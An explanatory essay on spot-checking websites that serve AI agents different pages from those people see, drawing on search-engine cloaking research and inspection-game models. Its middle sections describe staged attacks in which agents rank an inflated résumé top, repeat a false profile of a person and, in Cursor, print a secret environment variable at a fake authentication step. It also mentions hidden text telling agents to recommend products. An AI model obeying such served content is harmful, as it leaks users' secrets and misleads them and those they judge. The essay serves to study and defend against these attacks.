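# Undeclared spot checks as a deterrent to web content aimed at AI agents

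## Tailored pages and the idea of checking them covertly

An undeclared spot check is a second, unannounced visit to a web page that an AI agent has already opened under its own name. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone, such as finding a hotel or ranking job applicants, and opens web pages along the way. Some agents identify themselves to the sites they visit. A site operator who recognises one can send it a different page from the one people see, and the person who set the task will normally never look at the agent's version. Under the proposal, somebody would fetch a small random share of pages again while posing as an ordinary browser, compare the two copies, and penalise sites whose copies differ without good reason. The hope is that operators who cannot tell which visitor is the check will stop sending different pages.

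No published paper appears to make this argument in full. Security researchers have proposed the checks and economists have studied audits in other fields, but the link between the two is mostly inference.

### How a server identifies an agent

Every page view starts with a request, in which the visitor's program sends the address it wants and a few lines of information about itself, called headers. Browsers generally identify themselves in the User-Agent header of every request, as *User-Agent Client Hints* explains. That specification comes from WICG, a community group that works on browser standards. AI companies use the same header. OpenAI lists separate strings for GPTBot, which collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot, which supplies ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User, which opens a page when a user's question calls for it.

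But anyone can put any string in that header. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft from the IETF, the standards body for internet protocols, lists this as the first drawback of the User-Agent string. It adds that an agent running on the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. So companies supply a second signal, the IP address, which identifies the machine or network that sent the request. OpenAI publishes the addresses its three bots use, and a server can check the sender's address against them. This works fairly well, though Meunier and Major point out that cloud companies own many of these addresses and rent them out, so a published list does little to tie an address to the firm behind the agent.

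Their draft describes a third signal, a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a web address. For each request, the agent's software signs parts of the message with the private key, including at least the site's name or the page's full address, and adds a header that points to the public key. The server fetches that key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. If the check passes, somebody with the private key signed the message, but the agent may still be malicious.

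The signals can conflict. In August 2025, Willison, a programmer, captured the headers of a ChatGPT agent request and found an ordinary Chrome User-Agent string alongside a signature that named chatgpt.com. A server that checked only the User-Agent would have classified the request as coming from a person.

Four companies that filter traffic for websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) already verify these signatures automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, so site operators do not have to write the checking code themselves. OpenAI's purpose is to stop firewalls from blocking its browser, but a site can also use the signatures to choose which page to serve a visitor. Meunier and Major's table of use cases includes "Providing different content to bots".

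A declared fetch is a page request that identifies its sender as an AI agent by any of these signals. An undeclared fetch is an automated request that carries none of them and looks like an ordinary browser's. Meunier and Major insist that a server can infer nothing about the sender of an unsigned request, including whether it is a machine or a person.

Only seven of the 30 prominent agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) publish stable User-Agent strings and IP ranges. Six openly use Chrome-like strings and residential or local addresses, which makes their traffic resemble a person's. At least 17 fall in neither group. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, and its entry in the index, *ChatGPT Agent*, concludes, as Willison's capture suggests, that the signature is a better identity than the User-Agent string, which is not stable.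 Staufer and colleagues relied on public documentation up to the end of 2025 and emails with developers, few of whom sent substantive comments. They did not test what the agents transmit. They also counted a little-used business tool the same as ChatGPT, so their figures cannot be read as shares of traffic. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), which measured requests at the receiving end, also found undeclared fetches, tracing content from six of 18 AI systems to requests with generic browser strings.

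### Tailoring and harmless adaptation

Choosing a page by these signals takes very little work. *Quick Tip* (King, 2026), a how-to by a search-marketing consultant, includes a script for doing so that King puts at forty lines. The script runs in front of the website and checks the User-Agent string for any of fifteen names, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and PerplexityBot. If it finds one, it returns a copy of the page in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. All other visitors get the normal page.

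There is nothing wrong with simplifying a page's format for AI agents. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and layout code uses up a lot of them. One Cloudflare post that King cites takes 16,180 tokens as a web page and 3,150 as Markdown, so the agent gets the same facts with less to read. In *Markdown, llms.txt and AI crawlers* on dri.es, a site owner reports making every page available in Markdown and finding that bots fetched both versions.

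Tailoring means serving declared agents content that differs in substance from what people get, in order to influence the agent. A faithful Markdown copy is not tailored, because its substance is the same. Nor is an outdated copy that shows last month's price, because the difference isn't meant to influence the agent. Outdated copies are still a real worry when only bots receive them. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's search engine Bing asking how a site owner would even know that the Markdown version was "half-broken", since no person reads it. PPC Land reports that Google's systems treat content that only bots receive as potential manipulation, whatever the site's stated reason. That rule is easy to apply, but it also puts honest Markdown copies under suspicion.

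King's second recommendation is harder to classify. He advises publishers to load their original data through a separate script file and return an error when an AI crawler requests that file, so that people see the data but the crawler finds an empty box. The aim is to stop competitors from having a chatbot rewrite expensive research, which is defensible, and the site is not trying to steer the agent. Still, the agent's user gets a poorer answer with no hint that something is missing. This probably falls just outside the definition of tailoring above, but a comparison of the two copies would flag it as readily as it would flag a lie. A checker therefore needs a rule for judging the differences it finds, and intent will often be hard to judge.

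King also remarks in passing that adding text only for bots would be a workable tactic, and that ChatGPT, unlike Google, has no guidelines for site owners to break. He has a point, since a site can't be penalized for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. Search engines spent years building rules against the same tactic, which they call cloaking.

### What two staged tests found

In October 2025 the AI-security company SPLX published two tests in which a server changed its page for AI visitors. The more informative one, in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), concerned hiring. The researchers invented a job, evaluation criteria and five candidates, each with a résumé on a web page. For four candidates, people and AI agents received the same text. For the fifth, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI visitors a version with grander job titles, extra leadership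 claims and achievements phrased to appeal to an automated evaluator.

Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, fetched the pages and gave Carter the highest score, 88 out of 100. The researchers then gave the same model local files of the résumés that people see, and Carter came last with 26. The other four candidates kept their earlier scores (78, 38, 34 and 27), so the switch from web pages to files is unlikely to explain Carter's drop. SPLX reports one ranking per condition and mentions no repeats, so the size of the gap is approximate.

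Carter could have put the same inflated claims on her public page, but the server's rule meant that a former employer who looked her up would never see them.

SPLX's other test used a website for a made-up designer, Zerphina Quortane. The site showed people an ordinary portfolio but gave AI agents a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed invented project failures. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the false version, and SPLX says that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency. A page's operator could use this method to harm a real person, who would see nothing wrong when opening the page in a browser.

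The second demonstration, in *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), aimed to steal secrets. Zychlinski set up an internal website with documentation for a programming interface. The server gave people the documentation, but when it recognised an agent it returned a false authentication step. This asked the agent to prove itself with the value of an environment variable, a setting on the user's computer where programmers often keep secret keys, and supplied the command that prints it. In Zychlinski's design, the server then returns the real documentation, so the task finishes normally and the user has no reason to suspect anything. The attack succeeded in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with all three models he tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

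The paper does not give the number of runs. It also has no measurement of how reliably the server distinguished agents from people, which matters most for spot checks. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

Neither demonstration measures how common tailoring is. In both, the researchers built the site, wrote the altered page and chose the agent that would visit it. SPLX also sells protection against the problem it describes, and Zychlinski leaves a survey of the live web to future work. The tests do show that the method takes little effort and that it worked on agents of that generation. It is not known how many operators use it on real visitors, and a sampling scheme would be one way to find out.

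### The argument for covert checks

In the attack Zychlinski describes, the server sends the altered page only when the signs strongly indicate that the visitor is an agent. People, known security crawlers and any visitor it cannot classify all get the harmless version. This makes covert checks look promising, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to be fairly sure of the visitor before acting, and anything that makes agents harder to recognise works against him.

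Every agent could stop declaring itself. Zychlinski suggests something close to this, with agents randomising their User-Agent strings, screen sizes and other browser properties to blend in with human traffic. But Meunier and Major name reasons for agents to declare themselves: transparency rules for automated systems, sites' need to manage their resources, and protection against impostors. An agent that always hides gives these up, and whether it may hide at all is in dispute. Spot checks are a compromise in which the agent declares itself on nearly every visit, with a small number of undeclared fetches to check what it receives.

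The deterrence argument assumes that an operator gains something each time a tailored page sways a declared agent. Suppose a checker picks some declared fetches at random and pairs each with an undeclared fetch of the same page at nearly the same time. The declared fetch looks like any other visit from that agent, and the undeclared one looks like a visit from any other customer, so the operator cannot recognize a check and risks exposure each time he tailors a page. He could avoid this by sending the tailored page to everyone, but then people would see it, which defeats the purpose. If the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss is larger than the gain from one visit, tailoring is not worthwhile. The checker can achieve this while looking at only a fraction of pages.

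All of this depends on the undeclared fetch passing for a customer and on somebody being able to impose the loss. Zychlinski comes closest to the proposal when he recommends disguised crawlers to expose cloaking. He treats them as a means of detection and does not discuss how often they should run or what should happen to the sites they catch.

Three kinds of organisation could do the checking. The companies that sell agents are the obvious candidates, because they already make the declared fetches and can keep the copies, so they would only need to add a matching undeclared fetch. They can also penalise a site by telling their agents to avoid it. OpenAI already runs a checker of a sort, OAI-AdsBot, which may visit the landing page of an advertisement submitted to ChatGPT to see whether the page complies with policy. But its User-Agent string identifies it, so an advertiser could show it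 a clean page and everyone else a different one. A vendor might also be slow to punish a large advertiser or a publisher whose content it needs.

Independent auditors, such as university groups or consumer organisations, would not have that conflict and could compare how sites treat agents from rival companies. However, they would have trouble making the declared visit in each pair. Anyone can copy GPTBot's User-Agent string, but a valid signature for chatgpt.com requires OpenAI's private key. As sites rely more on signatures, outside auditors will increasingly need the vendor's cooperation, or will have to use the agent as paying customers and work from what it reports about the page.

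Regulators have the same difficulty, though a regulator with the legal power could demand a vendor's records of what its agents received. Regulators could also impose fines, which vendors and auditors cannot. A vendor can penalize a site only by withholding the traffic that its own agents bring, which may be a small loss for a site that relies mainly on human visitors.

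## How paired fetches expose tailoring: the search-engine precedent

Since at least 1999, when search marketers were talking about "cloaking", search engines have had to deal with sites that show one page to machines and another to people. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) describe a typical case in *Cloak and Dagger*. In May 2011, a Google search for a celebrity's Twitter account returned a link to a page that seemed to be about her, because the site had given text and pictures about her to Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search index. People who clicked the link were led to a fake antivirus product.

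Tailoring for AI agents follows the same pattern, with the agent in the crawler's place. It is harder to notice because an agent's user rarely opens the page, whereas people who clicked a misleading search result could see that the page had nothing to do with their search. Researchers and search companies spent years working out how to compare the copy served to crawlers with the copy served to people.

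### The steps of a paired fetch

Ordinary pages change all the time for reasons unrelated to who requests them. Most of the procedure for comparing two downloads of a page therefore exists to separate those changes from tailoring.

The checker must choose pages at random for the checks to deter tailoring, since an operator who can guess which pages will be checked will tailor the others. Researchers who only wanted to find cloaking looked where it was profitable. Wang and colleagues searched for drug names and found that the share of cloaked results varied widely with the wording. Google's results were 61% cloaked for "viagra 50mg canada", but 7% for the median term. A checker could draw more often from the categories where tailoring is profitable, as long as every page keeps some chance of selection.

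The undeclared request in each pair has to look like a customer's visit in every respect that the site might examine, and a browser's User-Agent string is often not enough. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) described spammers who showed the spam only to visitors who had clicked on a search result. The server can tell because browsers usually report the previous page's address in a header called Referer. In one of their examples, an address on a University of Virginia student site produced three different pages in October 2006. Anyone who went there directly, as an investigator would, got a bogus "page cannot be found" message. Some sites also wait for a click before they show the real content. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a study mostly by Google staff, estimated that 10.6% of cloaked search results and 18.0%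 of cloaked advertisements did this.

The requests should go out at nearly the same time. Invernizzi and colleagues set no limit on the time between visits, and some of their false alarms came from pages that had changed in the meantime. Pham, Santos and Freire (2016), in *Understanding Website Behavior based on User Agent*, sent theirs simultaneously from machines with different IP addresses, which also made it harder for a site to link the requests.

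Researchers outside the search companies had to imitate the crawler for one of the two fetches. Wang and colleagues used the User-Agent string of Googlebot, Google's crawler, but their requests did not come from Google's addresses, so a site that checked addresses could detect the forgery. They argued that the method would still work because the site had to show its scam to people who clicked, so whatever it sent to a fake Googlebot would differ from what those people got. To test this, they refetched 20,000 cloaked results through Google Translate, which does use Google's addresses. More than half of the sites checked the address, and the original method had caught all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample seems to have consisted of pages that the method had already flagged.

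The argument fails for AI agents in any case. If a site tailors its page only for requests with a valid ChatGPT signature, an auditor who forges the agent's name will get the ordinary page twice and conclude that the site is honest. So the declared request has to come from the agent itself.

The checker then repeats both requests. Wu and Davison (2006), in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, give the example of a college homepage that features a different professor each time it loads. One browser copy and one crawler copy would differ even though the college treats all visitors alike. They therefore downloaded four copies, in the order browser, crawler, browser, crawler. If the two browser copies differ from each other about as much as they differ from the crawler copies, the page simply changes between loads. If each side's copies are consistent but the two sides differ, the server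 is probably choosing content by visitor.

Pham and colleagues show how much variation a checker will find without this step. They requested 1.3 million websites under six different User-Agent strings, including a browser's, two search crawlers' and an empty one. For 6.5% of the addresses, the status codes, which report success or an error, differed between strings. About 201,000 of the 717,000 pages that loaded normally under all six strings varied in length. They made only one successful request per string, so we can't tell how many of those pages changed because of the string and how many would have changed anyway.

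To avoid downloading every page four times, Wu and Davison first compared a browser's copy with a crawler's copy. They downloaded a second pair only if the crawler's copy had more than a set number of extra words or links. This filter worked because spammers nearly always stuffed the crawler's copy with additional keywords. A site that tailors content for AI agents may instead remove a sentence or change a number, so a checker would need a different filter or would have to download all four copies of every page.

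After downloading, the checker removes differences that have innocent causes, such as timestamps and rotating headlines. Wu and Davison also found harmless differences in links. Some servers put session identifiers, which tell one visitor from another, in the links they sent to browsers but not in those they sent to crawlers. Others left out advertising links for crawlers, which helps a search engine. To compare an agent's Markdown copy with the ordinary page, the checker would also have to reduce the page to plain text.

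Wang and colleagues then ran three comparisons. First they broke each page's text into overlapping fragments, converted these into numerical signatures and discarded any pair whose signatures differed by 10% or less, which removed nearly 90% of the pages. Next they compared the browser's copy with the snippet, the excerpt that a search engine prints below a link, because the snippet comes from what the real crawler received. This removed 56% of the remaining pages. Finally they compared the layout code, since a blog's structure rarely changes even when its words change daily. The snippet comparison is a useful precedent for auditors who can't sign requests as an agent, because a passage that the agent quotes in its answer is evidence of what the site sent it.

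Invernizzi and colleagues added screenshots, images, page topics and the chain of redirects to the comparison, and divided many of the differences by how much the page varied between repeated visits. They trained a classifier, a program that learns thresholds from labelled examples, instead of setting them by hand.

None of these measures captures what a page claims. SPLX's altered résumé still described the same candidate, and a hotel that quoted agents a higher price might change only one figure. A filter that discards pairs sharing 90% of their text would discard such cases too. To find tailoring, the checker has to extract the claims in both copies (prices, conditions, qualifications) and compare them one by one. A language model could probably do this, but the text may have been written to influence language models, so a person should review what it flags and some of what it passes.

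A flagged page then needs a second pair of fetches, preferably from a new IP address. Two of the ten cloaking packages that Invernizzi and colleagues obtained from underground sellers could show each address the real content only once every 24 hours, and anyone who returned sooner got the harmless page meant for crawlers.

Finally, the checker stores the evidence. Invernizzi and colleagues saved the code and a screenshot after every successful fetch and logged the network traffic. To penalise a site, a checker needs at least these records and the time and headers of each request, because the operator can remove the altered page within minutes and deny it existed.

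### Microsoft's disguised checks

A search engine already has the copy of each page it indexes that was served to its crawler, so to check for tailoring it only needs the copy an ordinary visitor would get. In 2007 Microsoft began collecting those second copies without saying so.

The company had recently taken the opposite position in public. Bing's *Search robots in disguise*, a 2006 post by the team behind what was then called Live Search, told site owners that well-behaved bots identify themselves with a unique User-Agent string. It listed the team's own crawlers, including MSNBot. In August 2007, site owners began finding visits in their logs that appeared to come from Live Search results for words unrelated to their pages, many of them pornographic. One site owner quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Weird Referrals From Microsoft's Live Search?* (2007) had thousands of these visits.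 A log entry in Search Engine Land's *Microsoft’s Adult & Pharma Referrals Are Search Quality Tests* shows the User-Agent string of Internet Explorer 7.

In early September a Microsoft representative confirmed that these were official tests and warned that sites which blocked them might disappear from the index, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* (2007). In December Microsoft explained that a bot which did not identify itself as MSNBot had been fetching pages so that the company could compare them with the versions MSNBot received, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System Have Been Fixed*. Microsoft said the bot obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that bots should not fetch, by following the copy MSNBot had already downloaded.

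Microsoft was in effect running paired fetches across the web, and the evidence for this is good because its explanation matches what site owners had recorded independently. The bot also annoyed many people. It downloaded advertisements, which inflated advertisers' view counts. Some traffic software counted it as human visitors, and its invented search terms confused site owners who wanted to know how people found them. Microsoft apologised, reduced the traffic and promised to use only relevant search terms. When Search Engine Roundtable asked whether it had consulted Google or Yahoo, the company replied that the major engines' methods had "some commonalities" and that it could speak only for its own (*Live Search's Spam Fake Referrals Were Cloaking Tests, Says Microsoft*, 2007).

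The requests were also poorly disguised. They came from Microsoft addresses, and their referral strings all ended in one of two codes, so a cloaker who checked his logs could have learned to recognise them. Search Engine Land made this objection at the time.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft To Fix Fake Referrer Data From Live Search* (2009) reports that the visits came back in January 2008, in July 2008 and again in the spring of 2009, when Microsoft apologised once more. In August 2008 a member of the WebmasterWorld forum suggested that a cloaking detector "might explain why these hits look human, but aren't". Microsoft's *Live Search is listening* confirms that the company was still looking for malicious cloaking, and Softpedia's *Microsoft Patches MSNBot Live Search Crawler* quotes a member of the team saying that they had modified "the cloaking detector" to send fewer requests.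 Later reports are less solid. Search Engine Roundtable's *BingBot Hiding User Agent?* (2011) relies on a single site owner's claim that Bing was crawling under an ordinary browser's name, and says that its writer did not check the claim against his own logs.

Google has said less about its methods. The clearest example comes from Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who often answered site owners' questions. *A quick word about cloaking* describes how he tested WebmasterWorld, which had shown people a registration form where Googlebot saw the discussion. He did a paired fetch by hand, searching on Google, clicking the top result and checking that he got the same page as Googlebot. Search Engine Land reports that Cutts also said Google checks by algorithm, but neither statement shows whether the automated checks hide that they come from Google. Invernizzi and colleagues sent disguised browsers from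 Google's cloud, mobile networks and their own homes, but for a research project.

Google and Microsoft also differed over what to punish. Search Engine Land described Google's message in 2007 as a ban on all cloaking, though in practice Google allowed exceptions, such as a programme that let publishers give searchers one free article. PPC Land describes Google as similarly strict today about pages served only to bots. Microsoft said that some cloaking was legitimate and that it tried to allow for this, but it advised against all cloaking, partly because an automated check has trouble judging intent and might hurt innocent sites. It offered those sites a manual review.

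### How much cloaking the comparisons found

Wu and Davison collected 257 popular queries in early 2005 and looked at the top 200 Google results for each. About 9% of the pages sent crawlers different content from what they sent people. After examining roughly 1,000 examples by hand, they concluded that many could do a search engine no harm. They therefore called any such difference *syntactic* cloaking, and used *semantic* cloaking for the subset in which the meaning differs in a way likely to deceive the ranking algorithm. Tailoring, as opposed to harmless adaptation, is close to semantic cloaking.

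They trained a classifier on 162 features of the four copies. In the test set, 93% of the pages it flagged used semantic cloaking (its precision), and it found 85% of the pages that did (its recall). They applied it to the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites edited by volunteers, and estimated that more than 50,000 of the listed pages used semantic cloaking.

Wang and colleagues tracked cloaking from March to August 2011 by submitting trending search terms every four hours and drug-related terms every day to Google, Yahoo and Bing. They examined 47 million results, visiting each page as a person arriving from a search, as Googlebot, and as a person arriving directly. For drug-related terms, an average of 9.4% of Google's top 100 results were cloaked, against 7.7% on Yahoo and 4.0% on Bing. For trending terms, Google's figure was about 1%. When the researchers inspected samples of flagged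 results by hand, 29 of 317 from Google and 9 of 75 from Yahoo were benign, meaning that the servers had sent different content but not to deceive anyone.

Invernizzi and colleagues used the largest set of disguises, 11 profiles that combined different browsers, networks and ways of arriving at a page. They visited every page three times under each profile, or 33 fetches per page. They trained the classifier on 75,079 popular sites that they presumed honest and 19,867 known cloaked shopfronts, most of them selling counterfeit luxury goods. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. They applied it to 135,577 other addresses and found that 11.7% of the top 100 Google results for luxury brands cloaked, as did 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile apps.

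The figures of 9%, 9.4% and 11.7% are not good evidence of a slow rise, because the three groups used different search terms and definitions, and the second and third deliberately searched where they expected the most tailoring. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against such comparisons.

Still, cloaking was common in those neighbourhoods in 2016, after search engines had spent at least ten years looking for it and removing the sites they caught. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes spot checks will deter tailoring, but how discouraging depends on why the cloakers carried on. Wang and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending terms on Google dropped out of the top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. After a week, about 65% had gone, compared with 35%. Some of that difference is probably due to Google catching them, though the pages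 may also have lost their ranking in other ways. But most cloaked results lasted at least 12 hours. Wang and colleagues concluded that cloaking would be profitable as long as getting a page into the results cost less than the page earned in 12 hours, which they thought was probably the case.

When a search engine removed a cloaked page, the cloaker lost only the page's remaining days and could replace it. Cloakers also frequently broke into established sites to borrow their reputation, and 27.6% of the cloaked drug results on Google were under .edu or .org addresses. The lost listing would then belong to a college or charity that didn't know about the cloaking, because anyone who opened the page directly saw the normal version. A hotel chain or newspaper that tailors its own pages for AI agents has much more to lose and can't simply start again under another name, so it may respond to checks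 that a seller of counterfeit handbags ignores.

Nobody knows how much cloaking there would have been without the checks. Bing had the least cloaking of the three engines, only about 0.25% for trending terms in the first two months, but Microsoft's disguised crawler may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that cloakers weren't targeting Bing, since the large networks of linked pages they built to raise their rankings appeared repeatedly on Google and Yahoo but not on Bing. Microsoft told Search Engine Land that spam had fallen significantly after its autumn 2007 update, but it gave no figures and did not separate the effect of the checks from that of the other changes.

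Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to keep improving, and proposed getting the second copy from users' browsers instead of disguised crawlers. A search engine could attach a short digest of what its crawler saw to each link, and the user's browser would compare it with the page it received and warn the user if they differed greatly. In another version, browsers would report digests anonymously to the search engine, which would fetch the page again before removing anything. The same idea would work for AI agents if enough people agreed to let their browsers supply the human copy. However, a digest must not leak what someone sees on a page that requires a login, and dishonest users could send false reports to get a rival removed.

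### Why one flag is not enough

Suppose the 0.9% error rate is the chance that a check flags a site that isn't tailoring, and that errors are independent from one check to the next. The chance that an honest site gets through 100 checks without a flag is then 0.991^100, or about 40%, so the site has about a 60% chance of at least one false flag. After 1,000 checks, a false flag is practically certain. A vendor that dropped sites at the first flag would end up dropping the most popular ones, because its agents visit them most.

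The checker also needs to know how many of the flags are right. Suppose for illustration that 1% of sites tailor and that the detection probability *d*, the chance that a check on a tailoring site exposes it, is 50%. Invernizzi and colleagues caught 82% of their cloaked pages with 33 fetches per page, so 50% is a guess at what one pair of fetches could do. Among 10,000 sites, one check each would flag 50 of the 100 that tailor and 89 of the 9,900 that don't, so only 36% of the flags would be right. If only one site in 1,000 tailors, the share falls to about 5%.

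Checking the flagged sites a second time seems to solve the problem. If the errors are independent, the second check flags half of the 50 tailoring sites again but fewer than one of the 89 honest ones. About 97% of the sites flagged twice are then tailoring their content. The two checks together miss three quarters of all tailoring sites, although the checker can come back to them later.

But the errors aren't independent. Suppose an honest site sends agents a shortened Markdown copy that leaves out the customer reviews. If the first pair flags it, every later pair will too, because the difference is permanent. The table gives the results for the same 10,000 sites when some or all of the false flags have lasting causes like this.

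| Rule for accusing a site | Tailoring sites accused | Honest sites accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 50 | 89 | 36% |
| Two flags, all errors independent | 25 | 0.8 | 97% |
| Two flags, a third of false flags permanent | 25 | 30 | 45% |
| Two flags, all false flags permanent | 25 | 89 | 22% |

In the last row, the second check makes matters worse because it clears half of the flagged tailoring sites and none of the flagged honest ones. This assumes that the second check has an even chance of catching a tailoring site that failed the first. A site that always tailors in an obvious way would fail every time, so the second check would change nothing. Either way, repeating the fetch tests whether the difference is stable, and it is stable for both faithful and deceptive agent versions.

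A second check removes some of the errors that Invernizzi and colleagues found, such as those caused by a page revised between two visits. Others can recur, because a site that uses a protection service like Cloudflare's might block the same checker repeatedly. Cloudflare blocked a fraction of their visits with a "checking your browser" page, which the classifier mistook for something malicious. A sensible procedure therefore has a person or program read both copies of each flagged page and decide whether the facts that matter to the user differ. If the site publishes the address of its Markdown version, the checker can approve that version once and afterwards look only for changes to it.

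Blocked requests need a separate rule because many sites openly refuse AI crawlers, and a refusal is not tailoring. Wang and colleagues discarded every pair in which either request produced an error, about 4% of their pages. This avoids mistaking refusals for tailoring, but it also misses cloaking that uses errors. Invernizzi and colleagues found that 12.0% of cloaked search results worked by giving a "page not found" or similar error to the visitors the site wanted to keep out.

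When errors are mostly accidental, counting flags over many checks works much better than reacting to a single flag. In 100 checks, an honest site should get about one flag, while a site that tailors every visit should get about 50 if *d* is one half. An honest site has about a 0.2% chance of getting five or more. A site that tailors only one visit in 20 would also usually stay below five, but it would give up most of the profit from tailoring.

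The 0.9% false-positive rate may not carry over to a single pair of declared and undeclared fetches, which provides much less evidence. Invernizzi and colleagues measured it after 33 fetches per page, using honest pages from a list of the web's most popular sites and a classifier that had learned to tolerate mobile layouts. They could also have chosen a different rate, since a stricter classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more cloaking, and they found no natural point at which to stop. The 9.1% from Wang and colleagues is a different measure, the share of flagged results that turned out to be benign. The corresponding figure in the example above is 64%. Theirs was lower partly because cloaking was common among the results they examined and partly because they flagged a page only after it failed three tests.

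### Text that everyone receives

A paired fetch detects only differences between the two copies. If a site sends the same altered page to everyone, the copies match, and *d* is zero however many times the checker repeats the fetch.

An operator can exploit this by writing text that affects agents but that people never notice. White text on a white background is invisible in a browser, but an agent that reads the page's code will still read it. The same goes for text in a tiny font or in the descriptive fields that browsers don't display. The hidden text might tell an agent to recommend the product, or it might just make claims that the visible page doesn't. Search spammers used similar tricks, and Wang and colleagues found pages for Googlebot that contained large numbers of links hidden by the page's styling.

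To find this, the checker must instead compare the text in a page's code with the text a person would see on the screen. One copy of the page is enough, whether or not the fetch is declared. Invernizzi and colleagues compared screenshots across visitors, so hidden text that was the same for every visitor would have passed. This kind of check also raises false alarms, because honest pages contain plenty of text that isn't on display, such as menus that open on a click and descriptions of images for blind users.

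Both comparisons also miss persuasive text that a site shows to every visitor. A seller can fill the public page with phrases that appeal to language models and that people skim over.

Covert checks would presumably push some operators from tailoring towards these methods. That might still be an improvement, because a competitor or a journalist can find text that everyone receives. Hidden text is harder to notice, but anyone who opens the page's code can read it.

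Paired fetches also miss differences that depend on who the agent is working for. Suppose an airline recognises a logged-in customer's agent and offers her a worse fare than she would get in her own browser. An undeclared fetch from a stranger's browser can't reproduce her account, history or past prices, so the checker has nothing to compare the offer with. She could log in and check the fare herself, but it may have changed by then.

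## The inspection game behind the argument

Search engines kept finding and removing cloaked pages, and cloakers kept making new ones. Whether the same would happen with AI agents depends on what a site gains by tailoring, what it loses when a checker catches it, and how often the checker looks. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes these as mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, which may have an interest in breaking the rules, is following them. A survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), traces the subject from arms control in the 1960s to later uses in accounting and pollution. Nobody seems to have published a version for websites and AI agents. The version below adapts a game about theft from *Punishment Deters Crime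 Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009).

### The deterrence condition

On each declared visit, the site either tailors the page or doesn't, and the checker either pairs the visit with an undeclared fetch or doesn't. Neither knows the other's choice beforehand. The site gains *g* from a tailored visit and keeps it even if the checker finds out, because the agent has already read the page. A check exposes a tailored page with probability *d*, in which case the site loses *F*. The checker loses *k* on each check and gains *r* for catching a tailoring site. It also loses *h* for each tailored page, because of harm to the user that the check comes too late to prevent. The table gives average payoffs.

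| | Checker checks | Checker doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Site tailors | Site: g − dF. Checker: dr − k − h | Site: g. Checker: −h |
| Site doesn't tailor | Site: 0. Checker: −k | Site: 0. Checker: 0 |

If the checker pairs a share *p* of visits, tailoring one visit brings the site g − p × d × F on average, and honesty brings it zero. Tailoring therefore loses money when

p × d × F > g.

Suppose a tailored visit earns a site 10 cents, the penalty is $10, and a check exposes tailoring half the time. The checker then has to pair more than 2% of visits to deter tailoring. The threshold is the same for a site that tailors every visit until the checker catches it. If the checker pairs 2% of visits, the site has a 1% chance of being caught on each visit, so it lasts 100 visits on average and earns $10, which equals the penalty.

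The three factors multiply, so a checker whose comparison works half as well must check twice as often or impose twice the penalty. If d × F is less than *g*, even checking every visit won't be a deterrent. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) derives the same threshold for a general inspector who misses some violations. In that model, a violator who is caught loses the profit and pays a fine, so *F* corresponds to their sum.

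### What false alarms change

An honest site also runs a risk, because a check flags it by mistake with probability *a*. If a false flag brings the same penalty, honesty costs p × a × F per visit, and the site will compare that with what it gets from tailoring. The condition becomes

p × (d − a) × F > g.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992) prove a more general form of this in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. In their model, an inspectee obeys the rules if the average payoff from violating, allowing for missed detections, is no higher than the average loss from false alarms. They assume that a false alarm harms the inspectee less than a detected violation. This assumption suits a checker who offers a manual review, as Microsoft did, because a site cleared on review loses only some time and traffic. The term a × F then shrinks, which makes deterrence easier.

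With the 0.9% error rate that Invernizzi and colleagues measured, the required rate in the example rises only from 2% to 2.04%. If *a* were 30%, it would rise to 5%. If *a* equals *d*, no penalty is large enough, because the site gets flagged equally often whatever it does. For example, if the comparison flags a site's faithful Markdown copy every time, adding a lie to the copy doesn't increase the operator's chance of being penalized.

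Raising the penalty *F* doesn't reduce the burden on honest sites either. If a checker checks just often enough to deter tailoring, an honest site loses a × g / (d − a) per visit on average. This amount doesn't depend on *F*, because a larger penalty allows proportionally fewer checks. With a 0.9% error rate, the burden is about 0.2 cents per visit. At 30% it is 15 cents, which is more than tailoring would earn, so a sensible operator might block AI agents.

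The checker also has to decide how many false alarms to accept. In Avenhaus and Okada's solution, the inspector accepts just enough to make violation unprofitable. They also find that if payoffs don't depend on timing, the inspector can wait until the end before raising an alarm, since every further observation adds information. This is another reason to count flags over many checks. But waiting has a downside on the web, because users keep receiving the tailored pages in the meantime.

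### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

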